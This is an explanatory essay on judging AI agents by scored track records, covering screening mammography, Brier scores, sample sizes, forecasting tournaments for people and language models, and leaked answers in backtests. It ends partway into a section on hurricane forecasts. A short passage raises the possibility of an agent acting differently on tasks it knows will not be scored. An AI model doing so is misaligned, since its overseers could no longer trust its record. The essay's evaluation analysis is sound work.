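# Judging AI agents by their track record when single results cannot be checked

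## What a track record is and what it can show

People now give a good deal of work to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on someone's behalf. For some of that work, nobody can tell on delivery whether the result is right. Reading a screening mammogram is one example. A woman without symptoms has her breasts X-rayed, a radiologist working with AI software examines the images, and the clinic tells her they are clear. No quick test can confirm this. If the radiologist and the software missed a tumour, the mistake may not be discovered until she develops an interval cancer, which is a breast cancer found after a clear screening result and before the next scheduled appointment.

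A screening programme can still count interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear scan and before the next one is due. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports the figures from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomised about 106,000 women. Interval cancers appeared in 1.55 of every 1,000 women in the arm with AI-supported reading and in 1.76 of every 1,000 in the arm with standard reading by two radiologists, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On these figures, the programme can let software take over part of the reading with some confidence that interval cancers will not rise by much (the 95% range for the ratio of the AI arm's rate to the standard arm's is 0.65 to 1.18). The figures cannot show whether a particular woman's scan was clear.

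Per-task verification means checking each result before relying on it. It suits work that is easy to check, such as a mathematical proof that a computer program can verify line by line. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper on how people and AI systems might assign work to one another, puts open-ended research at the opposite extreme, where the delegator needs either an agent they already trust or expensive human oversight. One ground for such trust is a track record, the scored history of an agent's past work, including its failures. It is based on a scored sample, the part of that work that someone compared with what happened later or with a qualified person's judgment. The paper also distinguishes an agent's reputation, meaning its verifiable public history, from trust, which it treats as a threshold that each delegator sets for the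 task at hand. An agent with an excellent history can therefore still fall short when the stakes are high enough.

### Outcomes and expert verdicts

An outcome is a later event that shows whether a result was right, such as whether a patient develops cancer. An expert verdict is a qualified person's judgment of a result. Evaluators use one when no outcome is available or when the outcome would come too late.

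Outcomes don't depend on anyone's opinion, but they arrive late and reflect luck as well as the quality of the work. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one is due, give an idea of how much luck is involved. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, had radiologists re-examine the screening images of 119 women in a Swiss programme who later had such a cancer. In 82 cases (68.9%) the radiologists found no visible sign of disease even in hindsight; they classed the other 37 as potentially missed. A similar review of 46 cases, *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, classed 17% as outright misses, 41% as correctly read, and the rest as showing minimal signs. A record that counted every interval cancer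 as the radiologist's error would therefore include many failures that no radiologist could have avoided. The opposite error, giving credit for careless work, is harder to notice because a careless reading of a healthy woman's scan leads to the same good outcome as a careful one.

Expert verdicts can come sooner, and an expert can judge the work by what was knowable at the time, but experts disagree, sometimes widely. In *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating*, 30 reviewers judged whether patients had suffered adverse events, meaning harm from their medical care, and the researchers used a statistical model to estimate each reviewer's accuracy. The best reviewer recognised 93% of the true cases and the worst under 6%, with a mean of 65%. The share of harmless cases that reviewers correctly cleared ranged from 50% to 98%, with a mean of 82%. An agent's score on this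 kind of work would depend heavily on who graded it. Pooling verdicts helps, though few organisations can afford 30 reviewers per case. When at least 14 of the 30 reviewers saw an adverse event, the probability that one had occurred exceeded 99%.

### Scoring stated probabilities

Many delegated results are probabilities, and the usual measure for these is the Brier score. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not), averaged over forecasts. Lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 if it does not. A forecaster who always says 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens.

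The measure comes from the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that forecasters often find it easier to work out which forecast will score well than to analyse the weather. Scoring by the squared gap removes this incentive, because forecasters expect the best score when they state what they believe. If a forecaster believes an event has probability p but states q, the expected penalty is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which equals p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term doesn't depend on q, and the second is zero only when q equals p. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.8 expects a penalty of 0.16 for stating 0.8, 0.20 for stating 1, and 0.25 for stating 0.5. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule.

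A Brier score means little without a baseline, such as the score of a simple rule or of a human doing the same tasks. Brier illustrated this with ten forecasts of rain. His original scale adds the errors for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2, and halving a score converts it to the modern scale. The forecaster scored 0.19. Rain fell on three of the ten occasions, and a forecaster who said 30% each time would have scored 0.42. Baselines matter just as much for work that is either right or wrong. In MASAI, fewer than 10 women in 1,000 had a cancer found at screening or in the interval afterwards, so calling every scan clear would be right more than 99% of the time but would find no cancers.

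A good Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so that events given 80% happen about 80% of the time. Discrimination is the ability to assign higher probabilities to results that turn out right than to those that turn out wrong. An agent that succeeds at 70% of its tasks and reports 70% confidence in every one is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.21, but its confidence doesn't help its user decide which results to check. If it instead reports 90% on half of its tasks and 50% on the other half, and both figures are accurate, it still succeeds 70% of the time, but its Brier score falls to 0.17 and its user knows to check the 50% results first. An agent can also discriminate perfectly but be badly overconfident, for example by stating 95% before every success and 90% before every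 failure. Its user can correct for the overconfidence once enough results have been scored.

### How much a sample of a given size can show

If a reviewer checks n results and the true failure rate is p, the chance of finding no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that remains plausible after n checks without a failure. Then n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is close to −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Two hundred checks without a failure bound the failure rate at about 1.5% with 95% confidence, and 1,000 checks at about 0.3%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reporting series of operations without a death or complication. They credit it to Hanley and give it for n above 30.

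A clean run is good evidence against common failures but not against rare ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows this with a safety test of 520 prompts and two models, one of which produces harmful output half as often as the other. If their rates are 1% and 0.5%, 520 clean results shift the odds towards the safer model by a factor of almost 14. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the factor is 1.3.

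Most records contain some failures. Ten failures in 200 checks make an observed rate of 5%, and the 95% confidence range for the true rate runs from roughly 3% to 9%. That range comes from a formula known as the Wilson interval. The more familiar recipe, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, gives 2% to 8%, and with zero failures its width shrinks to nothing, as though a clean run proved perfection. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tried both on simulated evaluations in which they knew the true success rate. Even with 100 questions, the familiar recipe's 95% intervals contained the truth only 92.5% of the time; the Wilson interval did better, and they recommend it for small samples. More data narrows the range slowly, roughly with the square root of the number of checks, as the Wilson intervals for one and the same observed rate of 5% show:

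| Failures | Scored tasks | 95% range for the true failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.9% to 24% |
| 10 | 200 | 2.7% to 9.0% |
| 100 | 2,000 | 4.1% to 6.0% |

Small samples often cannot show whether an agent is good enough, so *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing AI agents, allows a result of "inconclusive" as well as pass and fail. In its worked example, an agent must succeed at least 85% of the time, but after 50 trials the lower end of the estimated range for its success rate is 78.9%. The agent may well meet the requirement, but 50 trials are not enough to confirm it.

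Comparisons between agents need more data still. Take one agent that succeeds 90% of the time and another that succeeds 95% of the time. By convention, researchers want a test that declares a difference in only 5% of cases when the agents are in fact equal (counting errors in both directions, hence "two-sided"), and that detects a real difference in 80% of cases (its "power"). *Statistical primer* gives the standard formula for the number of scored tasks per agent:

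n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and p̄ is their average. With rates of 0.90 and 0.95, the bracket is 0.730 + 0.312 = 1.042. Squaring it gives 1.086, and dividing by 0.05² gives about 430 tasks for each agent. *Outcome measurements in orthopedic* gives 433 patients per group for the same problem, a surgical trial with failure rates of 5% and 10%. The number of tasks depends mostly on the size of the gap between the two rates. Telling 90% from 99% takes about 100 tasks for each agent, and telling 90% from 92.5% takes about 2,000.

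The simplest way to update an estimated success rate as a record grows week by week is to use the Beta distribution, a curve with two parameters that spreads probability over all possible success rates. The curve starts as Beta(1, 1), which is flat, or uniform, because every success rate is treated as equally likely before any work is scored. Each success adds one to the first parameter and each failure adds one to the second. After 190 successes and 10 failures, the curve is Beta(191, 11), with a mean of 191/202, or 94.6%. This is slightly below the raw 95% because the flat start counts as one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. If the next 50 tasks bring 45 successes, the curve becomes Beta(236, 16) and the mean falls to 93.7%.

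The mean alone doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. In *Earned Autonomy*, an account of a home-made trust system for office agents, the game developer Schachter contrasts Beta(9, 1) with Beta(90, 10). Both have a mean of 90%. But Beta(9, 1) is based on eight successes and no failures, and leaves a one in twenty chance that the true rate is below 72%. Beta(90, 10) is based on 98 scored tasks, and leaves the same chance that the true rate is below about 85%. In Schachter's system, an agent with the shorter record must still ask for approval before it acts.

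### What the arithmetic takes for granted

These figures hold only if the scored tasks are a random sample of the agent's work, the agent has not changed since, new tasks resemble the old ones, the verdicts are sound, and the agent behaves the same whether or not it will be scored. If any of these assumptions is false, collecting more data of the same kind does not fix the problem.

Random sampling fails most easily through selective observation, which means seeing outcomes only for some tasks, such as those that someone delegated or approved. In mammography, clinics call women with suspicious scans back for further tests, so false alarms soon come to light. A scan that the reader called clear gets no follow-up until symptoms appear or the next appointment is due. A record drawn up too early would therefore contain most of the false alarms and hardly any of the missed cancers. Related tasks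 cause a subtler problem because their results are not independent. Bowyer and colleagues mention tests that ask several questions about a single passage of text, where an agent that finds the passage hard will tend to get several answers wrong. The effective sample size is the number of independent cases that would provide as much information as the related ones. It can be far smaller than the number of scored tasks, as with repeated forecasts of one hurricane.

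Agents also change, often without a change of name. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of the same mammography software. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers and the older one to 87.1%, but they hardly differed on interval cancers (44.5% and 45.0%). The older version's record is therefore a fair guide to the newer one's performance on interval cancers, but a poorer guide on screen-detected ones. Schachter reports that one agent's emails became noticeably worse after the provider updated the underlying model. Because the system gives old scores less weight, the agent lost its permission to act alone within two weeks. Schachter estimates that a plain running total would have masked the decline for months.

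Transfer is the degree to which performance on past tasks predicts performance on new or different ones, and it depends on whether the new tasks are enough like the old ones. Sánchez cites a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that was already in clinical use when independent researchers tested it. It scored 0.63 at distinguishing patients who would develop sepsis from those who wouldn't, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

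Unsound verdicts can make agents much harder to tell apart. Suppose a reviewer with the average accuracy from the adverse-event study, who recognises 65% of true failures and clears 82% of good work, graded the two agents from the sample-size calculation. The agent that truly fails 5% of the time would appear to fail about 20% of the time, because most of its recorded failures would be good work the reviewer had wrongly faulted. The agent that truly fails 10% of the time would appear to fail about 23% of the time. The gap would shrink from 5 percentage points to a little over 2, and telling the agents apart would take about 4,800 scored tasks each, up from 430.

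Answer keys can also be wrong. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) left out 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer service test for agents, because earlier researchers had found errors in them, such as wrong answers in the key. Without these tasks, the agents' measured accuracy rose and their calibration looked better, because an agent that is confident and right seems overconfident when the key is wrong. User approval is even less reliable. Schachter found that users were approving drafts they had largely rewritten, and that the system had been counting each one as a full success.

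If an agent can tell which tasks someone will score, its track record describes its behaviour on those tasks only. An agent that gains from a good record may have reason to act differently on the other tasks, and no formula can correct for that.

### Good averages and single errors

Even when every assumption holds, a track record only describes a class of tasks. An agent with a true success rate of 95% will deliver about five wrong results in the next hundred, but a user can't tell from the rate which five. To tell which, the user must either verify the results or rely on a signal that comes with each one, most obviously the agent's stated confidence.

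An agent's stated confidence is a poor signal when taken at face value. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), agents built on three companies' models estimated the chance that finished solutions to 100 programming tasks were correct. The GPT agent's estimates averaged 73% against an actual success rate of 35%, the Gemini agent's 77% against 22%, and the Claude agent's 61% against 27%. Across all the models and methods in the study, 62% of the estimates for failed solutions were 70% or higher. An adversarial style of review lowered the share of such overconfident estimates from 72% to 45%, but many failures still received high estimates. Confidence partway through a job is no more reliable. On the long tasks in *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents at the halfway point were 77% confident on average but succeeded 31% of the time.

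A user who knows the record can adjust for overconfidence, provided that the agent is more confident in its correct results than in its wrong ones. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found that calibration had improved noticeably in the recent ones. Discrimination had also improved on τ-bench, but not on GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks that involve web browsing and handling files. Some of the newest models discriminated worse on GAIA than their predecessors. A model can evidently estimate how often it fails without being able to tell which results are wrong. In the researchers' view, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work, yet unacceptable as a system that acts alone.

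## Forecasting tournaments for people and language models

A forecast can't be checked when it is made, but it can be once the outcome is known. Forecasting therefore has some of the longest and best-kept track records of any work that can't be checked immediately. Researchers have scored forecasts by political experts since the 1980s, by large numbers of volunteers since 2011, and more recently by large language models (LLMs), the text-trained AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude.

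### Tetlock's study of political experts

In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going and what would come next (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). He began collecting experts' forecasts and continued until 2003. By then, 284 people who made their living commenting or advising on political and economic trends had given him more than 82,000 probabilities. He published his analysis in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

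A typical question asked the expert to divide 100% among three possible futures, such as a country's growth rate staying about the same, rising or falling. The 82,000 probabilities therefore make up about 27,000 forecasts, or a little under 100 per expert. Tetlock asked experts about countries inside and outside their specialism, and compared their answers with those of several simple rules. One rule gave each future a probability of one third. Others used how often each kind of change had happened in the past, or assumed the latest trend would continue. Tetlock also fitted formal statistical models.

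The experts were less well calibrated than the rule of equal thirds, although they had some ability to tell more likely futures from less likely ones, which that rule lacks. Rules that extrapolated recent trends did at least as well as the experts, and the statistical models did clearly better. Specialists were hardly more accurate on their own subject than well-read outsiders. Experts who drew on many ideas and doubted their own conclusions outperformed those who explained everything with one big theory, but even they did not beat the statistical models. The experts easily outperformed a group of undergraduates, and would have looked competent if that had been the only baseline.

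### From one year's scores to the next

Tetlock's experts had no particular reason to improve. In 2011 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, started a four-year tournament in which several university teams competed to answer nearly 500 forecasting questions about world affairs. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led one of the teams, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers and scored each person's forecasts. Tetlock and Gardner describe the project in *Superforecasting* (2015).

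After the first year, the project picked out about 60 of its 2,800 volunteers, roughly the top 2%, and called them superforecasters. Their scores had averaged 0.25 on Brier's original scale, compared with 0.37 for everyone else. On the modern scale, those averages are 0.125 and 0.185.

Some of that lead of 0.06 was bound to be luck, because the project had chosen the superforecasters by the same scores that gave them the lead. Extreme results tend to be followed by less extreme ones, which is called regression to the mean. The weaker the correlation between one year's scores and the next year's, the larger the effect. Tetlock and Gardner put that correlation at about 0.65, so a forecaster who scored well above average one year could expect to keep about 65% of that distance the next. If nothing else had changed, the superforecasters' lead should have shrunk from 0.06 to about 0.04. If scores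 also followed a bell curve, only a little over a quarter of the top 2% would have finished in the top 2% again.

About 70% of superforecasters kept their place from one year to the next, and the group's lead grew. The most likely explanation is that their working conditions had changed. The project put them into small teams together, so their second-year scores reflected good colleagues and extra motivation as well as individual skill. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project and sells forecasts, reports in *Not So Fast* that teams consistently outperformed individuals in the project's randomised trials. One year's scores were evidently good enough to identify people worth supporting. The correlation of 0.65 is a better guide than the 70% to how well the scores alone predicted later performance.

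### How many questions a record needs

Two forecasters who answer the same questions face the same difficulty and the same surprises, so the fairest comparison uses the difference between their scores on each question. Let d be the gap between their mean Brier scores and s the standard deviation of the per-question difference, a measure of how much that difference varies from one question to the next. With the same conventions as before (a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap), the number of shared questions needed is:

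n = (2.80 × s ÷ d)²

The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.842, the two constants in the earlier formula. If the gap is 0.02 and the standard deviation is 0.10, then n = 14² = 196, or about 200 questions. Halving the gap always quadruples the number of questions, so a gap of 0.01 requires n = 28² = 784, or about 800.

On these assumptions, one year of the Good Judgment Project was more than enough to tell superforecasters from ordinary volunteers, since detecting a gap of 0.06 takes only about 20 questions. A year was far too short to rank the superforecasters against each other, because distinguishing two whose true scores differed by 0.01 would have taken more questions than the whole tournament asked. Tetlock's experts, who made just under 100 forecasts each, could be told apart only if their true scores differed by nearly 0.03.

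The standard deviation of the per-question difference in scores is smaller when two forecasters make similar forecasts. FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting agents, reports in *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) that its system led the best single-model agent in its comparison by 0.010. The margin of error was about 0.003 on 1,810 shared questions, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.065. With that standard deviation, detecting a gap of 0.01 takes about 330 questions. Two of the other agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, differed by 0.0005, and separating them would take more than 100,000 questions.

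All these figures assume independent questions. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, asked which of 15 countries would confirm infections with a strain of mpox by the end of 2024. The answers all depended partly on how widely the virus spread, so the effective sample size was somewhere between one and 15. For its 2024 tournament, Metaculus proposed to give each question in a group of N logically related ones a weight of log₂(N + 1) ÷ (N + 1). Three related questions then count as 1.5 independent ones, and 64 questions about which team will win a championship count as about six. When Metaculus applied weights to a provisional leaderboard, one bot rose from 13th to 6th, largely because three bad forecasts about geomagnetic storms now counted as one and a half. Another bot, with more than 100 scored forecasts, fell from 18th to 36th.

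### Passing a calibration test without knowledge

Calibration is far easier than accuracy. Where it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who says 50% every day is perfectly calibrated. That forecaster has to know how often it rains, but Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can get as close to perfect calibration as desired over a long enough run, whatever the weather does.

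The method depends on chance. An adversary who controlled the weather could easily defeat a fixed rule by making it rain whenever the rule gave a figure below 50% and keeping it dry otherwise. Random choice prevents this, because the adversary cannot know the next forecast. A later proof by Foster gives a simple recipe:

1. Use only the forecasts 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. For each one, keep a tally of how many more rainy days have followed it than it implied.
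2. The tally for 0% can never be negative and the tally for 100% can never be positive. Somewhere on the scale there must therefore be a forecast with a tally of zero, or two neighbours, such as 30% and 40%, where rain has come too often after the lower one and too rarely after the higher one.
3. If a forecast has a tally of zero, use it. Otherwise choose between the two neighbours at random, favouring the one whose tally is closer to zero.

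If it then rains, 40% looks better and 30% looks worse, and if it stays dry, the opposite happens. The random weights make these two effects nearly cancel on average. In the long run, the observed frequencies differ from the stated ones by at most about one step on the scale, and a finer scale brings them closer.

Sandroni later showed in *The Reproducible Properties of Correct Forecasts* (2003) that the problem extends well beyond calibration. For any test announced in advance and applied to a fixed number of forecasts, if a forecaster who knows the true probabilities is almost sure to pass, an ignorant forecaster who randomises cleverly is also almost sure to pass.

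The most practical solution is to compare forecasters with each other. Al-Najjar and Weinstein, in *Comparative Testing of Experts* (2008), studied a test that favours whichever of two forecasters gave the higher probability to what happened. If one knows the true probabilities, the ignorant one cannot reliably win unless its forecasts nearly match the informed one's on all but a limited number of occasions. Feinberg and Stewart reached a similar result the same year with a test that checks each forecaster's calibration separately for every combination of forecasts the group makes. Other tests require a complete theory in advance, including probabilities for histories that never occur, but may take unlimited time to expose an ignorant forecaster. Fortnow and Vohra (2009) constructed a test that an ignorant forecaster could not always pass without solving problems thought to be too hard for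 any practical computer.

The Brier score also helps because it rewards discrimination as well as calibration. Foster and Hart (2023) proved that a mechanical procedure can, over time, remove the calibration error from any forecaster's predictions without losing their discrimination. But no such procedure can add discrimination that the predictions lack. For someone choosing an agent, the useful record is therefore one that compares it with informed rivals on the same questions.

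### How ForecastBench and Metaculus score language models

The two best-known live tournaments for language models both make such comparisons. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an automated test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The test releases new questions every two weeks and scores the forecasts as outcomes arrive. Each round now has 500 questions. Half are "market questions" from prediction markets and forecasting sites, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. The other half are "dataset questions", which software generates from regularly updated statistics, such as whether protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%. Forecasters make up to eight forecasts for each dataset question, for dates between 7 days and 10 years ahead.

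Superforecasters and members of the public answered 200 ForecastBench questions in July 2024. Most of today's models did not exist then and have answered different questions, so comparing average scores would be misleading. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the institute instead subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from every forecaster's squared error. For market questions, the estimate is the market's own squared error. For dataset questions, a statistical model estimates every question's difficulty and every forecaster's ability together, using the questions that forecasters have in common. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench's public data, reports that the superforecasters' average squared error was 0.0830 on the 57 market questions that had resolved by August 2026.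 The market's was 0.1003 on the same questions, so the superforecasters' adjusted score on them is −0.0173.

Metaculus instead compares bots and people on shared questions. Developers enter bots in a tournament held every four months, and ten paid "Pro" forecasters with strong records answer about a third of the tournament's questions. The bots cannot see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus selects the ten best bots on the questions the Pros did not answer, combines their forecasts (by taking the median, for yes-or-no questions), and compares the result with the Pros' combined forecast on the shared questions. Selecting the bots on separate questions keeps luck in the selection from inflating the team's score. A tournament with more than 100 bots will produce some lucky winners, just as about three of 100 people who each toss a fair coin five times will get five heads.

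The Metaculus score is logarithmic. On a yes-or-no question, it is 100 times the difference between the natural logarithms of the probabilities that the bots and the Pros gave to the actual outcome. If the bots gave 60% to an event that occurred and the Pros gave 70%, the bots score 100 × (ln 0.6 − ln 0.7), or about −15. A score of zero means equal performance. Confident mistakes are penalized much more heavily than under the Brier score. In 2024 one bot put the chance that the song "Rockstar" would win a music award at 1%, while the median bot forecast was 62%. The song won, and the bot lost 383 points on that question. It ranked 40th among the bots at the time but first in the provisional comparison with the Pros, who had not answered the question.

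### The standings so far

When ForecastBench began in 2024, the superforecasters clearly beat the best of 17 language models, and the models did only about as well as the median member of the public. ForecastBench (2025) reports that an early leaderboard was based on 422 scored forecasts on dataset questions and 76 on market questions. By October 2025 the public had fallen from second place to 22nd. The superforecasters still led with an adjusted Brier score of 0.081, against 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model.

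The remaining gap between AI systems and superforecasters closed sooner than expected. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* reports that in early 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's trend line pointed to parity in May 2027. In July 2026 the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer statistically distinguish several AI systems from the superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, combines several models with searches for recent news. A test of whether it and the superforecasters were equally accurate gave a p-value of 0.41, so a gap at least as large as the observed one would be common if they were. On a preliminary leaderboard for dataset questions alone, 17 AI entries ranked above the superforecasters.

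Metaculus has a fresher human comparison, and it points the same way. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on 1 December 2026, gives the bot team's score against the Pros in each season with a Pro benchmark:

| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | Statistically clear lead for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
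| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The improvement between mid-2025 and spring 2026 is much too large to be chance. Metaculus gives a 95% range for the gap of −28.63 to −11.41 in the second quarter of 2025, on 93 shared questions, and of −4.87 to 2.37 in spring 2026, on 99. The change from spring to summer could easily be chance. The summer result has a p-value of 0.935, which implies a 95% range of roughly 6 points either way, so either side could be moderately better. The spring figures imply a standard deviation of about 18 points per question, so confirming a true gap of 1.25 points would take about 1,700 shared questions, or some 17 seasons at the present rate.

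Nine of the ten individual Pros outscored every bot in spring, and four of the ten did so in summer. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in August a bot led the Metaculus Cup, which people and bots enter together, and AI agents held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with Preseen, one of the companies that compete.

The ForecastBench result warrants more caution because its human forecasts are old. Good Judgment objects that the institute compares constantly improving machines with one set of forecasts from July 2024, which superforecasters made largely alone and with little updating. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the result, but the institute also lists the age of the human forecasts as a caveat and planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026.

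It is also unclear how much of the models' performance on market questions comes from their own forecasting. ForecastBench's tournament leaderboard lets models see the market price from ten days before the deadline. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with these prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. Dominus calculated what copying the market price would score on the Brier Index, where always forecasting 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. ForecastBench's own test models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, below the 70.9 they would have scored by copying it. On 11 August 2026, the superforecasters, who had also seen the prices, had a score of 75.6, and Cassi had 76.6.

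Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market price they were shown. None did significantly better once the analysis corrected for the number of tests. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest, and each would have done significantly better than the price if tested alone. The market price is therefore hard to beat, and a buyer who can look it up for free should ask what an agent adds to it.

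### Why tests on past questions can leak answers

A live tournament takes months to show whether a change to an agent has helped. Developers can find out within hours by testing the agent on questions that have already resolved, but the agent may have access to the answers.

A model may have learned the answers to test questions during training. Developers publish a knowledge cutoff, the date after which a model should know nothing, and testers choose questions that resolved later. Karger and colleagues point out that these dates are estimates, and that the later stages of training can add more recent information. Web search can also leak answers. An article from the week after an election reveals the result, and an older page may too if its publisher has since updated it. Developers can unintentionally leak answers by repeatedly adjusting an agent until it does well on a fixed set of questions,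 which fits it to those outcomes.

Several papers have used such backtests to claim that language models match or beat the best human forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a Metaculus synthesis, treats these results as inconclusive because many of the papers report problems with leaked information. One of the claims rested on Brier scores of 0.0934 for the model and 0.0952 for a human crowd on 177 questions. The model led only after the researchers rescaled its probabilities; before that, it scored 0.0999. The sample was also far too small, since confirming a gap of 0.0018 would take about 10,000 questions even with the low standard deviation from FutureSearch's comparison.

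FutureSearch tries to prevent leaks by letting agents search only pages that it saved before the outcome was known. Its benchmark has 1,907 resolved questions, each with tens of thousands of these pages, and a full run costs about $2,000. The company says that rankings on the benchmark track rankings on live questions, and at the time of writing its agent was also first among 163 bots in the Metaculus summer tournament. But a model can still remember an outcome from its training, so every new model with a later cutoff makes some of the questions unusable. FutureSearch also acknowledges that a team can overfit a benchmark it uses for development, and treats live tournaments run by others as the real test.

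### Short forecasts and replaced models

Live tournaments avoid leaks but favour short forecasts. Metaculus chooses questions that resolve within the season, because it needs the scores to award prizes. ForecastBench also asks for long-range forecasts, but the 3-year forecasts from its July 2024 round come due in July 2027 and the 10-year ones in 2034. Until then, the record covers only the questions that have resolved, and Good Judgment notes in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that these lean towards the shortest horizons.

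Early results can also favour the wrong forecaster. Metaculus gives the example of 100 questions that each ask whether an event will happen within ten years. Each event has a 20% chance of happening and is equally likely to come at any time in that period. After one year, about two of the events will have happened, and none of the questions can have resolved as no yet. On those two questions, a perfect forecaster who said 20% has a Brier score of 0.64, which is worse than the 0.25 of an overoptimistic forecaster who said 50%. The perfect forecaster moves ahead only after ten years, when the 80 or so negative answers arrive, with 0.16 against 0.25. To avoid this selective observation, Metaculus left questions that resolved early out of its analysis until their scheduled date.

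A good short-range record may not carry over to longer horizons. FutureSearch ran Claude Opus 4.8 inside two harnesses (the software that lets a model search and read pages). The two versions tied on questions 30 days ahead, but at 60 days one had a Brier score of 0.154 and the other about 0.145. The difference at one year or ten years could be larger, smaller or reversed, and no tournament has run long enough to measure it at ten years.

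The kind of question matters too. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. A conditional question asks, for example, how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) criticizes the live tournaments for including questions on chess players' ratings and podcast rankings. A bank or a ministry would learn little from an agent's score on those.

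Developers also replace models faster than long-range forecasts resolve, so a model's long-range record may arrive too late to be useful. ForecastBench waits 50 days before it ranks a new entry because earlier rankings are too unstable. Metaculus needs most of a year for a full analysis. Its best in-house bot in the spring 2026 tournament used GPT-5.1 and made its forecasts between January and April. Wilson's analysis of that season, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, appeared on 2 September, and by then FutureSearch had compared agents that ran on GPT-5.5. The models that answered ForecastBench's first questions in 2024, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, will receive their 10-year scores in 2034, when hardly anyone will have a reason to use those models.

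FutureSearch's experiments suggest that it is risky to assume a system's track record still holds after its developer changes the model. Moving GPT-5.5 from FutureSearch's own harness to OpenAI's improved the score by 0.009. The equivalent change for Claude Opus 4.8 made no significant difference at a comparable effort setting and worsened the score at maximum effort. A developer who had tested only GPT-5.5 would have drawn the wrong conclusion about Claude, so an old record is at most a starting estimate for the new combination of model and harness.

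## Hurricane forecasts from Google DeepMind's model

A five-day hurricane forecast can be checked within a week, sooner than most questions in forecasting tournaments. In the Atlantic and the eastern Pacific, the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) compares its own forecasts and those of the main computer models with what each storm did, and publishes the results after every season. Google DeepMind released an experimental hurricane model in June 2025. By late October, NHC forecasters trusted it enough to let it influence their forecasts for Hurricane Melissa, the strongest hurricane on record to strike Jamaica. Meszaros (2026) reports in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* that new models usually need years of refinement before they have that influence.

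Traditional models solve the equations that govern the atmosphere, which takes a supercomputer hours. DeepMind instead trained its model on a reconstruction of past global weather and records of nearly 5,000 storms. The model produces 50 possible forecasts for each storm, and NHC scores their average. Google DeepMind's launch announcement, *How we're supporting better tropical cyclone prediction with AI* (2025), reports that for storms from 2023 and 2024, the model's five-day position forecasts were on average 140 km more accurate than those of the leading physics-based ensemble, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Researchers at Colorado State University also judged the model at least comparable to the best existing ones, but wanted the result confirmed on live forecasts.

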